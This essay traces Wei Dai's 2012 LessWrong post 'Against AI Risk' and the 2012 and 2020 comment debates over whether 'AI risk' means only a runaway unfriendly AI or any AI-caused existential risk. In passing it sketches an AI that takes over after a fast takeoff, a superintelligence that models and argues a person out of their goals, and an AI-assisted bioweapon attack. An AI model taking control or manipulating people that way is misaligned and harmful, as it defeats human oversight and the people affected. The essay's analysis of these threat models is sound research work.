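# Wei Dai's "Against 'AI Risk'" (2012) and the dispute over what "AI risk" covers

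## The 2012 post and the five dangers it lists

*Against "AI Risk"* is a 163-word post that Wei Dai published on 11 April 2012 on LessWrong, a group blog about clear reasoning and the long-term future. Dai asked why people around the blog worried so much about a single catastrophe, in which an artificial intelligence rapidly makes itself far more capable than humans and destroys them, when advanced technology could ruin the future in other ways. He listed five of those ways in bullet points without explaining them. The post had drawn 89 comments by February 2018, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, a catalogue of his writing. The day after the post appeared, Dai expanded one of his own comments into a second post.

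Dai is a programmer and cryptographer who wrote the cryptography library Crypto++ and in 1998 proposed b-money, a design for digital cash that the bitcoin white paper cites. In 2009 he introduced updateless decision theory on LessWrong, the idea that an agent should keep to the policy that looked best before it observed anything.

### LessWrong and the Singularity Institute

LessWrong opened in 2009. Its founder and dominant writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also worked at the Singularity Institute (SI), a nonprofit that studied the dangers of advanced AI. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the institute's founding to July 2000. The institute was small, with a 2010 budget of about $500,000 according to a commenter on Dai's post. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The blog and the institute shared so many people and ideas that Dai referred to them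 jointly as "SI/LW".

"Singularity" here means the period in which greater-than-human intelligence appears and transforms the world. AI is only one route to it. Another is uploading, or whole brain emulation, in which someone copies a human brain in enough detail to run the mind as software. The software can run faster than the original brain, or in many copies at once. Most of Dai's complaint depends on distinguishing the Singularity from AI.

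The institute worried most about FOOM, a very fast, local rise of one AI to superintelligence through self-improvement. The idea is older than the name. In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine good enough to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", and that the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving human beings. *AI Risk & Opportunity: A Timeline of Early Ideas and Arguments* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, includes the passage. On LessWrong, a superintelligence that shares human values is called a Friendly AI (FAI). One that does not is an unfriendly AI (UFAI), which can be dangerous without hating anyone if it pursues different goals more effectively than humans pursue theirs.

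An unfriendly AI would be an existential risk (x-risk), a danger of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's potential value. Some of the dangers on Dai's list leave everyone alive, so they count as existential risks only because of the lost value.

Outsiders already associated the institute with this one story. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel nicknamed it the "Scary Idea" in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He reported finding no clear logical argument for it, though he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. When Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell drafted a critical review, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Muehlhauser replied that he generally agreed with it. He said the complaints were either correct, or incorrect but not yet answered by SI in clear argumentative writing.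 So the confidence that Dai questioned in April 2012 did not rest on a complete published argument.

### The series whose title Dai disliked

By early March 2012 Muehlhauser had begun a series of LessWrong posts with *AI Risk and Opportunity: A Strategic Analysis* (2012). He asked readers to suppose they already accept that humanity faces a risk of extinction from AI and has a chance to shape a utopia built by AI, and then asked what to do about it. He wanted better predictions about which way to push the future and better estimates of the value of particular investments, such as raising awareness, forming a Friendly AI team, finding ways to confine an AI, and speeding up some technologies relative to others. He had to rely on argument rather than experiment, since nobody can try several intelligence explosions and keep the best one. By 7 April the series had five parts, including a history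 of earlier efforts, a list of open questions and a probability tree.

Muehlhauser took the series' guiding question, "In what direction should we nudge the future", from Dai. In a comment on the introduction, Dai proposed further questions, including whether to call the subject "AI safety strategies" or "Singularity strategies". He preferred the latter, which he had used in a post title the previous July. Muehlhauser copied two other suggestions from the same comment into *AI Risk & Opportunity: Questions We Want Answered* (2012), crediting them as "Wei Dai's notes", but left out the question about the name.

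That list of 25 questions is the best evidence that Dai was a little unfair, because it covers much more than a runaway AI. Muehlhauser asked how AI risk compares with other existential risks, whether to push on whole brain emulation, and how to model the economics of uploads. Still, he asked these questions under a title that already gave AI priority over the other risks.

### The argument of the post

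Four of the post's six sentences are questions, but together they make an argument. Dai suggested that Muehlhauser could have called his series "The Singularity, Risks and Opportunities". In Dai's view, by writing "AI" instead, Muehlhauser had assumed before the analysis began that the dangers worth studying and the opportunities worth pursuing both come from AI. Dai also did not see how even a thorough analysis could support that conclusion "with any confidence", given what anybody knew in 2012.

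"Against 'AI Risk'" is also about opportunities. Uploads or humans with enhanced intelligence might offer a better route to a good future than Friendly AI, but a strategist who has settled on AI in advance won't weigh them properly.

Muehlhauser had a fair defence, since his introduction opens with the word "Suppose" and an author may explore one part of a problem without denying that there are dangers elsewhere. That defence would be enough for a monograph on AI, but it is weaker for a series about which interventions to prioritize and how philanthropists can get the most x-risk reduction for their money, because the answers depend on the dangers outside the premise.

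Dai opens by charging that SI and LessWrong showed "apparently much less concern" for other disasters. The charge is about emphasis, since people in these circles knew about the alternatives. The best-known debate on FOOM was between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. The collected text, by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, has several chapters on uploads, including Hanson's "Emulations Go Foom" and "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap".

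In the post, Dai does not claim that AI is safe, assign any probabilities, or rank his five dangers against FOOM. When a commenter asked whether he meant that the other disasters are similarly bad and that SI could do as much about them, he answered, "Not quite". He meant that some risks of the Singularity are not AI risks, some of its opportunities are not AI opportunities, and they all affect one another. For example, success with Friendly AI would prevent war as much as it would prevent unfriendly AI.

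The post ends with an argument about reputation. Dai wrote that SI and LessWrong sometimes look like a doomsday cult, and that concentrating less on one particular doom would help. He wondered whether any doomsday cult admits that it does not know how the end will come. In the thread, he explained that a private message had prompted the post, and several commenters rejected the cult comparison. Unlike his other points, this one would hold even if FOOM were by far the most likely disaster, so it is not evidence about how likely FOOM is.

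### The five dangers and how each would work

Dai gave each danger only a phrase, so the mechanisms have to be inferred from the discussion around the post and the ordinary meaning of the terms.

**Biological or nanotechnological disaster.** In the simplest biological case, somebody releases an engineered pathogen, by accident or on purpose. Because the pathogen multiplies without further help, a small laboratory can do damage once possible only for armies. Nanotechnology, in the sense popularized by the engineer Eric Drexler, means machinery that builds things with atomic precision. Carl Shulman, who answered Dai's list item by item in the comments, thought the route to extinction would be mass-produced weapons that kill the survivors of an all-out war. He imagined devices that replicate in the wild and destroy the niche primitive humans would need, or robots numerous enough to hunt the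 survivors down over time.

**Malthusian uploads.** Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until wages fall to subsistence. Raising a human worker takes nearly twenty years, which slows the process, but copying an upload might take minutes.

In an invented example, one million uploads each earn $10 an hour and cost $1 an hour to run, so whoever runs one more copy gains $9 an hour. The wage halves whenever the number of uploads doubles. At two million, the wage is $5 and another copy still brings in $4 an hour. Copying stops being profitable only at ten million, when the wage has fallen to $1. If cheaper computers cut the running cost to ten cents, copying continues until there are 100 million uploads and the wage is ten cents. A human who lives by labour and needs $5 an hour can no longer earn enough once there are more than two million uploads.

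No single owner can stop this. If the wage is $3 an hour and the running cost is $1, an owner who declines to make copies gives up $2 an hour on each, and a competitor makes them instead. As the wage approaches the running cost, selection also acts on the uploads themselves. When both are $1, an upload that spends one hour of the day on music or friends cannot pay for its own computer, and copies of an upload with fewer interests replace it. The world could fill up with industrious minds that have lost nearly everything their originals cared about. Whether that is a disaster depends on one's ethics, since someone who counts every life barely worth living as a gain might welcome it.

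**Highly destructive war.** New weapons make war more destructive. Rival states arm because they fear each other, and in a crisis each may prefer striking first to waiting. Machines can intensify that rivalry. Muehlhauser's timeline quotes Cade, who argued in 1966 that major nations would have to either surrender control to mechanical ministers or submit to nations that had already done so.

**Bad memes and philosophies.** A meme is an idea that spreads from mind to mind. Ideas can catch on because they are flattering, frightening or useful in a quarrel, as well as because they are true. Dai feared ideas that would spread "among humans or posthumans" and override "our values". Posthumans are successors who have moved well beyond the human condition, and they make the problem worse. A person who adopts a bad philosophy may recover and eventually dies, but an upload could edit its own desires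 to match the philosophy and then make a million copies of itself. This is an abrupt form of value drift, which usually means a gradual change in what people or their successors value, in a direction they would not endorse on reflection.

A comment in the thread describes a deliberate version, in which a superintelligent AI, or a human with superintelligent tools, reads everything a person has written, models that person, and works out a series of arguments that will make them give up their goals. The commenter wanted a defence other than the obvious one of no longer listening to arguments, because that would end the person's moral and philosophical progress.

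**An upload singleton that ossifies.** A singleton is a single agent or authority that controls the world's future, in this case an upload or a group of uploads. Copies of one person would share memories and aims, so they might trust each other far more than strangers do. Dai, in his comment under Muehlhauser's introduction, credited Shulman with the insight that such singletons may be feasible. An upload singleton has a reason to forbid change, because any copy that revises its values could become a rival. It is safer to keep every copy close to the original, including its blind spots. *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, an essay sceptical that a rigid AI could produce conceptual revolutions, makes the related point that a singleton with fixed aims lacks the feedback that a society of minds and its changing culture provide. If that makes it slow to discover new things, it should also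 make it slow to discover its own mistakes.

Nobody has to die in this scenario, and daily life might be pleasant. Dai measured the loss against "the kind of superintelligence that our universe could support". The singleton falls short of that, and the shortfall becomes permanent once the singleton has ossified.

### Competition, values and philosophical error

The five dangers can be divided fairly well, with some overlap, among three topics Dai posted about on LessWrong between 2009 and 2013: cooperation between AIs, the nature of human values, and metaphilosophy (the study of how philosophical reasoning works). Dai himself did not sort the list.

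War and the Malthusian scenario are failures of coordination. Everyone involved might foresee the bad outcome and want to avoid it, yet still bring it about, because whoever holds back alone loses. Biological and nanotechnological disasters are only partly coordination failures. Racing states or companies may cut corners on safety, but a small group with a cheap pathogen could cause a disaster without any rival. *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, a later list that Dai created and Daniel Kokotajlo offered to maintain, separates these cases. One entry from 2021 covers narrow AI that lets many people destroy the world, for example by making weapons of mass destruction much cheaper. Another covers powerful actors who have both the ability and the incentive to devastate civilization. A treaty between great powers might deal with those actors but do little about the cheap weapons.

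The spread of bad ideas threatens values because people or their successors could survive but stop caring about what mattered. The Malthusian scenario also carries this danger, since competition there favours workers who want nothing except work.

Philosophical error can do damage even without rivalry or ill will, because people may be wrong about what is worth wanting or which arguments should persuade them. Bad philosophies are the most obvious example. Good remarked in 1982, in another passage that Muehlhauser collected, that the problems of philosophy were nowhere near solved after 2,500 years. An upload singleton, meaning an upload that took control of the world, would bring its own answers to those problems, and any errors in them could last.

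Sorting the list this way shows that work on one danger can make another worse. A single world authority is the standard remedy for war and runaway copying, but Dai feared such an authority in the form of an upload singleton. This is a reason to study the dangers together, whatever they are called. Shulman disagreed about the name, because he thought most of the list was already AI risk.

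## Which dangers the phrase "AI risk" covers

Shulman went through Dai's list in the comments on *Against "AI Risk"*. He wrote that uploads are artificial intelligence "by standard definitions", citing an article by the philosopher David Chalmers that uses the term that way, so he counted both the Malthusian scenario and the upload singleton as AI risk. On the item about bad ideas, he noted that people already fight over politics and norms without machines, but he thought the evolution of posthuman values could sensibly go under "AI risk". He did not count biological and nanotechnological disasters. He didn't say clearly whether war counted, only that it is hard to destroy all life in a war without AI, biotechnology or nanotechnology.

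These classifications depend mostly on the kind of mind involved. In Shulman's usage, a dangerous mind running on a computer is an AI risk whether programmers designed it or somebody scanned it from a brain. The rule is coherent, and it makes Muehlhauser's title look less careless, since a series on "AI risk" could then cover a whole economy of uploads. It is less clear in borderline cases, though. Another commenter pointed out that nanotechnology could make AI or uploads possible. That would be an AI risk too, but it might raise considerations that people don't usually discuss under that name.

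### What readers pictured in 2012

Dai said that the phrase "AI risk" brings to mind a narrower scenario than Shulman's definition covers, though he did not call the definition wrong. In that scenario, an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can reason across all subjects as people do) rapidly destroys human civilization. The AGI's makers might write it from scratch or take ideas from the brain, but it is not an upload.

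Shulman wondered what counted as a single scenario. He noted that Yudkowsky, in the debate with Hanson, had discussed separate AIs that divide up the universe and leave humanity no share, AIs that seem separate but have values from a common ancestor, and uploads that arrive first and then invent AIs that quickly surpass them. These examples differ more in how events unfold than in the outcome, since AIs that are not uploads end up in charge each time. None of them resembles a world of subsistence-wage uploads or a comfortable upload dictatorship.

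Dai cited two recent LessWrong posts as evidence. In one, whose title asks how best to formalize "the argument for AI risk from fast takeoff" in a compact way, a user called utilitymonster set out the institute's main fear as a chain of premises. An AI jumps quickly from a harmless level to superintelligence and maximizes some goal. Nobody has adequate controls in place, so it gains a decisive advantage. The team that built it failed to prepare, so its goals do not match ours, and civilization is ruined shortly afterwards. The post's content fits Dai's description, but its title is weaker evidence, because the words "from fast takeoff" would be unnecessary if "AI risk" already meant a fast takeoff.

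The other post is better evidence for Dai. *A Primer On Risks From AI*, by a user called XiXiDu, has a general title but describes only one scenario. Its argument is that people can produce intelligence deliberately, since blind evolution produced it, and that the resulting agent will improve itself, have goals that don't include our complicated values, and probably cause human extinction. XiXiDu, who also wrote the sceptical *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, explained that he wanted to check whether he had misunderstood the arguments, since he had not read Yudkowsky's main essays. The primer therefore records what a regular but unconvinced reader of LessWrong took "risks from AI" to mean.

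Dai also cited *Facing the Singularity*, Muehlhauser's introductory website, saying that it discussed this scenario but none of the others that Shulman called AI risk. Muehlhauser later retitled it *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. That version opens with the prediction that machines will surpass human intelligence this century.

Dai also quoted a passage from Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection about threats to civilization. In it, Yudkowsky imagines somebody who is nervous about AI and would rather scan human brains into computers and slowly upgrade them "before any AI is developed". That wording makes sense only if uploads are not AI. Shulman replied that insiders do contrast the two, while texts for a broad audience describe uploads as a form of AI. But Dai assumed that this book was for a fairly general audience. Judging by the table of contents,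 Yudkowsky's was the only chapter about AI risks, and it mentioned none of the three dangers that Shulman had classed as AI risk. This is Dai's strongest evidence against Shulman's distinction, because the chapter treats uploads as separate from AI even though it was apparently written for a general audience.

Dai finished by asking whether he had shown that many people who say or hear "AI risk" have something narrower in mind than Shulman did. He also asked whether Shulman could see that a newcomer would think the institute and the blog focused on a narrow range of scenarios. Shulman quoted the first question and answered "Yes," but he did not address the second or withdraw his own definition. Dai had picked a handful of texts from one small circle. They show that prominent writers there used the phrase narrowly, but they can't show how most people understood it.

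### The search for another name

Dai proposed "Singularity-related risks and opportunities" instead. Shulman thought this was worse than "AI risk", because to him "Singularity" suggested FOOM more strongly than "AI" did. Dai had no answer and asked whether anyone else had ideas.

One commenter offered "posthumanity" or "posthuman intelligence", but admitted that these sound a lot less respectable than "AI". The longest suggestion was "Threats and Opportunities Associated With Profound Sociotechnological Change", with "future-tech threats and opportunities" for informal use. Nobody took it up. It is hard to see how it could have caught on, since it would cover geoengineering as well as superintelligence, while "AI" was at least the name of an established academic field.

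The names that did change became less like what Dai had proposed. The Singularity Institute dropped "Singularity" from its name in 2013, and Muehlhauser renamed his website after the scenario that Dai wanted people to stop treating as the whole subject.

### The 2020 argument over shorthand

The dispute resumed in February 2020 in the comments on issue 80 of the Alignment Newsletter, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's digest of research on making AI systems do what people want. The issue was titled "Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists" (longtermists are people who give great weight to the far future). It summarized four conversations that the research group AI Impacts had held with optimistic researchers, including Shah.

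Shah expected that strong enough warning signs would make developers hold back until they could build an AI that was not trying to deceive people or work against them. Dai's usual standard also required solutions to philosophical problems. He asked whether longtermists should therefore work on whatever Shah's standard left out, since developers would probably meet that standard anyway. He added that some AI dangers would reduce the long-term value of the universe without killing everyone in the near term. Shah agreed with both points, and thought that dangers of that kind were more likely, other things being equal, because people would care less about them. Dai suggested that, in that case, the title should have said "some forms of AI risk".

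Shah replied that he was optimistic about the philosophical problems too, but he noted that all four researchers seemed to have taken "AI risk" to mean accidental technical AI risk, or harm from an AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. He called this "pretty strong evidence" of what people now think of when they hear the phrase, whatever its historical meaning. Dai suggested that AI Impacts might have asked its question in a way that invited such answers, or that the researchers had talked about their own specialty. Shah accepted that the interviews did not show which definition the four would endorse. The evidence was also limited because there were only four interviews, one of them with Shah himself.

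Matthew Barnett, another commenter, made the fullest case for the narrow sense. He said that "AI risk" is just shorthand for accidental technical AI risk, and he worried that if people stretched it to include philosophical failures and deliberate harm, they would no longer know what others meant by it. He also worried that the phrase would become a buzzword, as "the Singularity" had, that journalists would feel entitled to write about the Terminator, and that machine learning researchers would distrust everyone who used it. Outsiders might also assume that all attempts to reduce "AI risk" were equally worthwhile.

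Dai had an answer to each of these points. People could still use precise terms for particular dangers. They could attach the phrase to unrelated projects under either definition. The Terminator is an example of accidental technical AI risk, though not a realistic one, so a narrower definition would not stop newspapers from bringing it up. Even accidental technical problems are not all equally worth solving.

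He then asked whether Barnett had seen the misuse he feared, and whether a narrower definition would have prevented it. Barnett wasn't sure it would, but in his experience people outside these circles most often assume that AI risk is neither technical nor about accidents.

That reply weakens the case for the narrow meaning more than Barnett seems to have noticed. Shah said he was writing for a wide audience, and he expected most listeners to take "AI risk" to mean accidental harm from a system with the wrong goals. Barnett reported that most outsiders take it to mean something else. Both were relying on personal experience, and they can't both be right about the same public. If Barnett is right, Shah had no settled general usage to follow.

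### Dai's case for the broad sense

Dai wanted "AI risk" to mean AI-caused x-risk, which is any existential risk whose harm comes about through AI. In support, he cited the earliest considered use he could find, the title of Muehlhauser's 2012 series *AI Risk and Opportunity*, and said Muehlhauser had defined the phrase there as "the risk of AI-caused extinction". "Defined" is too strong, because those words come from the series' opening supposition, where Muehlhauser was setting up a question. Dai also had to widen "extinction" to "existential risk", which he thought reasonable, because otherwise the term would not cover an upload singleton that leaves everyone alive.

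Dai also argued from plain English that defining "AI risk" as one particular kind of AI risk is like defining "apple" as "red apple". Barnett answered that nobody wants "biorisk" to include the loss of biodiversity, although biodiversity is biological. Dai thought the "bio" in "biorisk" stood for "bioweapon", which makes the restriction less odd. Barnett had not known this, and he took his own ignorance as a sign of how easily such words mislead.

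Dai wanted to include philosophical failures as long as their consequences come about through AI, because he saw no clean line between philosophical and technical problems. He asked whether updateless decision theory was a technical or a philosophical advance. He also asked whether defining the right goals for an AI that rules the world is a technical or a philosophical problem, and why anyone should have to decide. Barnett thought the decision theory was definitely technical, since by "technical" he meant specific, mathematical and clear in the language of computer science, but he conceded that the two kinds of problem blend into each other.

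Barnett still objected to associating the problem with philosophy. Academic philosophers who discuss AI mostly argue about consciousness, intentionality and robot rights, which he considered low priorities, and he thought an overly philosophical approach had done the field more harm than good. He also thought that people who hear a problem is technical tend to learn something about it before forming a strong opinion. He compared this with physicists' frustration when strangers lecture them on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. This is a sensible reason to put the technical problems first when talking to outsiders, but it has no bearing on whether a philosophical mistake could ruin the future.

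Dai quoted a statement that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents had become "a prevailing approach in the field". Under that division, "AI risk" includes deliberate harm as well as accidents. He also described cases that fit neither category well. For example, an AI might produce a moral argument that is wrong but psychologically convincing, and a person who believes it might order the AI to do something terrible. This isn't an ordinary accident, because the AI followed its instructions, but "misuse" also sounds wrong because the person meant well.

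By the end of the discussion, Barnett said that Dai had mostly convinced him, chiefly through the historical argument, although he remained uneasy about using "AI risk" for every danger that arises from AI. Dai thought that they now had two clear terms, "technical accidental AI risk" and "AI-caused x-risk", and that they disagreed only about which one "AI risk" should be short for. Shah agreed, with the correction that about five people reading the comments had two clear terms, while everyone else used "a confusing mishmash". He doubted that anyone could settle on a definition and get the rest of the world to adopt it, so he tried to use words as other people did.

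Barnett found this odd, because Shah had objected to the common phrase "slow takeoff". Shah replied that some people use "slow takeoff" to mean progress without sudden jumps and others use it to mean progress that lasts centuries, so he could not tell which meaning a listener would take from it. He thought "AI risk" had a much more settled meaning.

### How Dai changed sides

In 2012 Dai argued that writers should not use "AI risk" for the whole subject, because people hear the phrase narrowly. Shah made nearly the same argument in 2020, objecting to Dai's own broad use of the phrase. Dai replied that the words should mean what they appear to mean, which resembles Shulman's position in 2012. Dai also told Barnett that the term "was expanded from the beginning". That is hard to reconcile with the examples of narrow use he had collected eight years earlier, and with the "Yes" he had got from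 Shulman.

Dai did not explain the change, but his purpose may have stayed the same. Both times he wanted people to keep thinking about dangers other than a runaway AI. In 2012 a new name might still have done that. By 2020 "AI risk" was firmly established, and the only way left was to keep its meaning broad.

The definitions give quite different results for the five dangers as he originally described them.

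| Danger | Shulman in 2012 | Accidental technical AI risk | AI-caused x-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or nanotechnological disaster | No | No | Only if AI helps cause it |
| Malthusian uploads | Yes | No | Yes, if uploads count as AI |
| Highly destructive war | No clear ruling | No | Only if AI helps cause it |
| Bad memes and philosophies | Posthuman values only | No | Only if AI helps cause it |
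| Upload singleton that ossifies | Yes | No | Yes, if uploads count as AI |

In none of the five does an AI pursue goals that its makers failed to intend, so the narrow sense excludes the entire list. It is easy to see why Dai resisted it. But his preferred sense doesn't recover the whole list either. A nuclear war or an engineered plague in which AI plays no part is still outside it. Stretching the phrase helps with uploads and does nothing for a plague of that kind. (His separate objection to the word "risk", which makes people think of sudden catastrophes, applies to every version.)

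### Official lists and AI-assisted biological weapons

A widely reported statement from 2023 still listed the subjects separately, much as Shulman had. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The people who signed it did not all understand it the same way. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, but explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the statement as comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, risks he considered worth taking seriously without panic.

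Official lists of AI risks have since come to include some biological dangers. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some thirty governments, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes biological and chemical attacks. Loss of control, the category closest to Dai's runaway AI, is only one of the malfunctions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

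Official usage in these two lists matches neither the narrow sense of "AI risk" nor Dai's broad sense. The 2025 report includes harms to privacy and the labour market, which are not existential, and neither document has a category for uploads.

AI-assisted biological weapons are a hard case for Shulman's way of classifying risks. Suppose someone with little laboratory training uses an AI model to find out why an experiment keeps failing, then makes and releases a working pathogen. By Shulman's 2012 ruling, this is a biological disaster and not an AI risk, because the pathogen causes the deaths and a human chose to release it. Yet the person might not have made the pathogen without the model. Shulman set aside wars "not involving AI", and he could have limited his exclusion of plagues in the same way. That would bring him close to Dai's 2020 definition.

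The repair also has a problem. Once most laboratories use AI for something, nearly every biological accident involves it, so it is more useful to ask how much difference the AI made. In a hypothetical example, 100 would-be attackers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a working pathogen unaided, and a 3 in 1,000 chance with an AI model. The expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 0.3, so two thirds of the danger is due to AI, even though an investigator who examined one successful attack might never learn whether that attacker would have succeeded without it. An AI company can reduce the two thirds by making its models refuse to help, but it can't reduce the remaining third. A DNA supplier that checks its orders could reduce both.

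## Whether concentrating on AI was justified anyway

Even if the phrase "AI risk" misled people, the Singularity Institute could have been right to spend its time on a runaway AI. Several commenters on *Against "AI Risk"* thought it was. Some argued that AI was a bigger and more neglected danger than the rest of Dai's list. Others argued that a Friendly AI would deal with the other dangers, or that a small group can do more about AI than about war.

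### Size and neglect

Shulman thought the risks he did not count as AI risk were smaller and less neglected than AI. He had looked into nuclear winter, biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate and geoengineering, and robotic weapons without minds of their own. He wrote that a grand overview of existential risks should cover all of these, but that Muehlhauser's series did not have to.

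Neglect can matter more than size. Suppose that AI is ten times as dangerous as engineered disease, and that each doubling of spending on a danger removes the same fraction of it. If the world spends $1 million a year on AI and $1 billion on disease, the next dollar does 10,000 times as much good if it goes to AI rather than disease. If spending on AI rises to $1 billion, the next dollar does only ten times as much good there.

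Shulman thought disease was a smaller existential risk than AI and much less neglected. An epidemic could be a catastrophe without threatening humanity's survival, whereas he thought AI's catastrophic and existential risks were close in size. Most people are about as willing to act against a catastrophe as against extinction, so disease attracts money anyway. By Shulman's account, Bill Gates thought AI the greater existential risk but preferred to work on disease, where he saw larger catastrophes in the medium term and better ways to prevent them. Early outbreaks also teach people how to guard against later ones. Someone who cares mainly about extinction should therefore expect others to spend more on disease than he would, and should put his own money elsewhere. This is a good argument, but it works only if ordinary health spending also protects against a pathogen designed to kill everyone,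 as disease surveillance would and malaria nets would not.

Experts on nuclear winter had told Shulman that even a global nuclear war was very unlikely to be an existential catastrophe. A commenter asked whether he was counting a drastic loss of technology. Shulman thought survivors would very probably recover, but someone replied that the easily reached coal and oil are gone, so a society thrown back to the technology of 1600 might stay there. Shulman answered that ruined cities hold most resources in a more accessible form than the ground does, and that biomass, hydropower and greater efficiency could replace expensive fuel. The next person to reply accepted this for metals such as aluminium, which is hard to refine but easy to reuse, but not for energy, because hydropower works only in some places, biomass holds less energy than coal, and efficient devices are often harder to make. The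 same commenter asked for sources for Shulman's claim that expert opinion favoured recovery, but nobody in the thread supplied any.

The sharpest exchange was about nanotechnology. A survey by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre that studied existential risks in general, gave it a lot of weight, and Yudkowsky often said he would turn to it if he knew AI was impossible. Shulman had read the specialist literature and was not impressed by the size of the danger or by the available ways to reduce it. A commenter objected that nanotechnology might let an undesirable singleton take over, and that LessWrong had almost ignored the topic. Shulman replied that he had spent between 50 and 300 hours on it, depending on what he counted, and had seen diminishing returns. The commenter accepted that Shulman need not spend more time on it, but still saw "a collective failure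 of attention", since some of the blog's many readers should already have been interested.

The commenter had the stronger argument. Fifty to 300 hours is between one and eight working weeks, which is enough for one person to set priorities. But Shulman had not written up his conclusions, so other readers could not check them. The commenter asked to see them, and Shulman said he would keep that in mind.

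### How large the danger from AI seemed

People who took AI seriously still disagreed about how dangerous it was. In the comments on *AI Risk and Opportunity*, Dai asked Stuart Armstrong, an FHI researcher, why his colleagues worried less than the Singularity Institute did. Armstrong said his colleagues ranked AI among the top risks, alongside nuclear war, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, pandemics and social collapse, but did not believe an AI would inevitably FOOM and take over. They had estimated conditional probabilities, such as the chance of AI this century, the chance of FOOM given AI, and the chance of doom given FOOM. Armstrong could not find the figures, but he recalled that each was between 20 and 80 percent and thought their product was between 10 and 20 percent.

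Small changes in the estimates can change a product like this a lot. With invented values of 80, 50 and 40 percent, the result is 16 percent. Adding ten percentage points to each step gives 27 percent, and subtracting ten gives about 8. Any of these results would be ample reason for a small institute to work on AI, but at 8 or 16 percent, other dangers could easily be of similar size.

Armstrong thought AI was the overwhelming risk, but he did not fully trust his opinion. He had come to FHI because of AI, while his colleagues had come through other subjects, and he spent much more time on LessWrong than they did. He suspected that this had anchored him, so his "considered opinion" was that AI was less risky than he individually believed. LessWrong's readers had more reason to make the same correction. One commenter on Dai's post explained the blog's focus by saying that people read Yudkowsky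 on AI and those who agreed tended to stay. Agreement among those who stayed is weak evidence that AI was the largest danger.

In September 2013, Dai and Muehlhauser tried to work out why they disagreed about strategy. Muehlhauser first guessed that they differed over how plausible the alternatives in Dai's 2012 list were. When Dai asked in which direction, Muehlhauser supposed that Dai thought the alternatives were more probable or worse than he did, "especially the first three" (biological or nanotechnological disaster, Malthusian uploads and war). He then suggested leaving the matter out of that thread to keep it focused.

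Unfortunately, they dropped the matter there, although "more probable" and "worse" call for different arguments. An expert on nuclear winter can help to estimate the chance that a war kills everyone, but that kind of expertise can't settle whether a world full of uploads working for subsistence wages would be bad.

### Friendly AI first

One commenter on Dai's post thought that which danger to tackle first mattered more than which was largest. If people get AI right, the commenter argued, they can have it deal with war and nanotechnology, and "getting the AI right" already includes avoiding a stagnant singleton. The commenter compared this to designing an upgrade for a favourite species. Fast feet or thick fur would each solve one problem, while a human-like brain would let the species solve all of them. The commenter added that the argument fails if the chance of making a Friendly AI is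 extremely low and the chances of fixing the other problems are much higher.

An invented example shows how likely success must be for Friendly AI to be the better project. Suppose unfriendly AI has a 40 percent chance of ruining the future, and war has a separate 10 percent chance. If nobody acts, the future survives with probability 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 percent. A team that works on preventing war can halve that danger, which raises the figure to 57 percent. A team that works on Friendly AI removes both dangers if it succeeds, but leaves the figure at 54 percent if it fails. With a 10 percent chance of success, the overall figure is 58.6 percent, so the team should choose Friendly AI. With a 1 percent chance, it is 54.5 percent, so the team should work on preventing war. The two choices are equal when the chance of success is about 6.5 percent.

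Some of the people closest to the problem, including Armstrong, thought a Friendly AI was unlikely to be ready in time. Armstrong therefore looked at other routes, including uploads and "oracle" AIs that only answer questions. In the 2013 exchange, Muehlhauser saw only a slim chance that a non-profit would build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI, and he thought MIRI's value probably lay elsewhere. He still expected safety work to help, and asked Dai whether he would prefer an AI built with 120 points of safety effort to one built with 40. Dai was not sure. He answered that an almost-Friendly AI could be worse than an indifferent one, because goals that produce suffering are close to good goals among the possible designs. If he was right, a failed attempt could leave the team in the example with less than 54 percent.

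Timing matters too, because a Friendly AI cannot prevent a war that happens before it is built. If the danger of war comes first in the example, success removes only the danger from AI, and the break-even chance of success rises from 6.5 to about 8.3 percent. A team with a 7 percent chance of success should then work on reducing the danger of war instead of on AI.

A commenter on *Steelmaning AI risk critiques* took the point about timing further. Suppose engineered viruses and AI would each have a 90 percent chance of causing extinction on their own, and the viruses come first. The total risk is 99 percent, of which viruses account for 90 points and AI for only 9. The commenter concluded that, if this is right, promoting AI as the main existential risk misallocates resources. But the conclusion does not follow from these numbers. Eliminating either risk would leave a 90 percent risk from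 the other, so each would reduce the total by the same 9 points.

Dai's best answer to "AI first" is that the influence runs both ways, since opportunities unrelated to AI also affect the risks from AI. The example treats the team's chance of success as fixed, but smarter researchers or a calmer world might raise it. Doing B before A could then be better even for someone who cares only about A. The introduction to Muehlhauser's series lists a related question from a 2011 workshop, about how difficult it would be to stabilize the world so that people could work on Friendly AI slowly.

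### What one team can do

Another commenter recalled that the institute justified its focus by arguing that one group could make more difference to AI than to the other problems. People only need to get self-improving AI right the first time, so one person who solved the right technical problems could eliminate the risk, whereas preventing war or upload labour requires all or most people to cooperate. Shulman said something similar about bad ideas. He thought shaping new technologies was more promising than "adding a few more voices" to the existing fights over politics and values.

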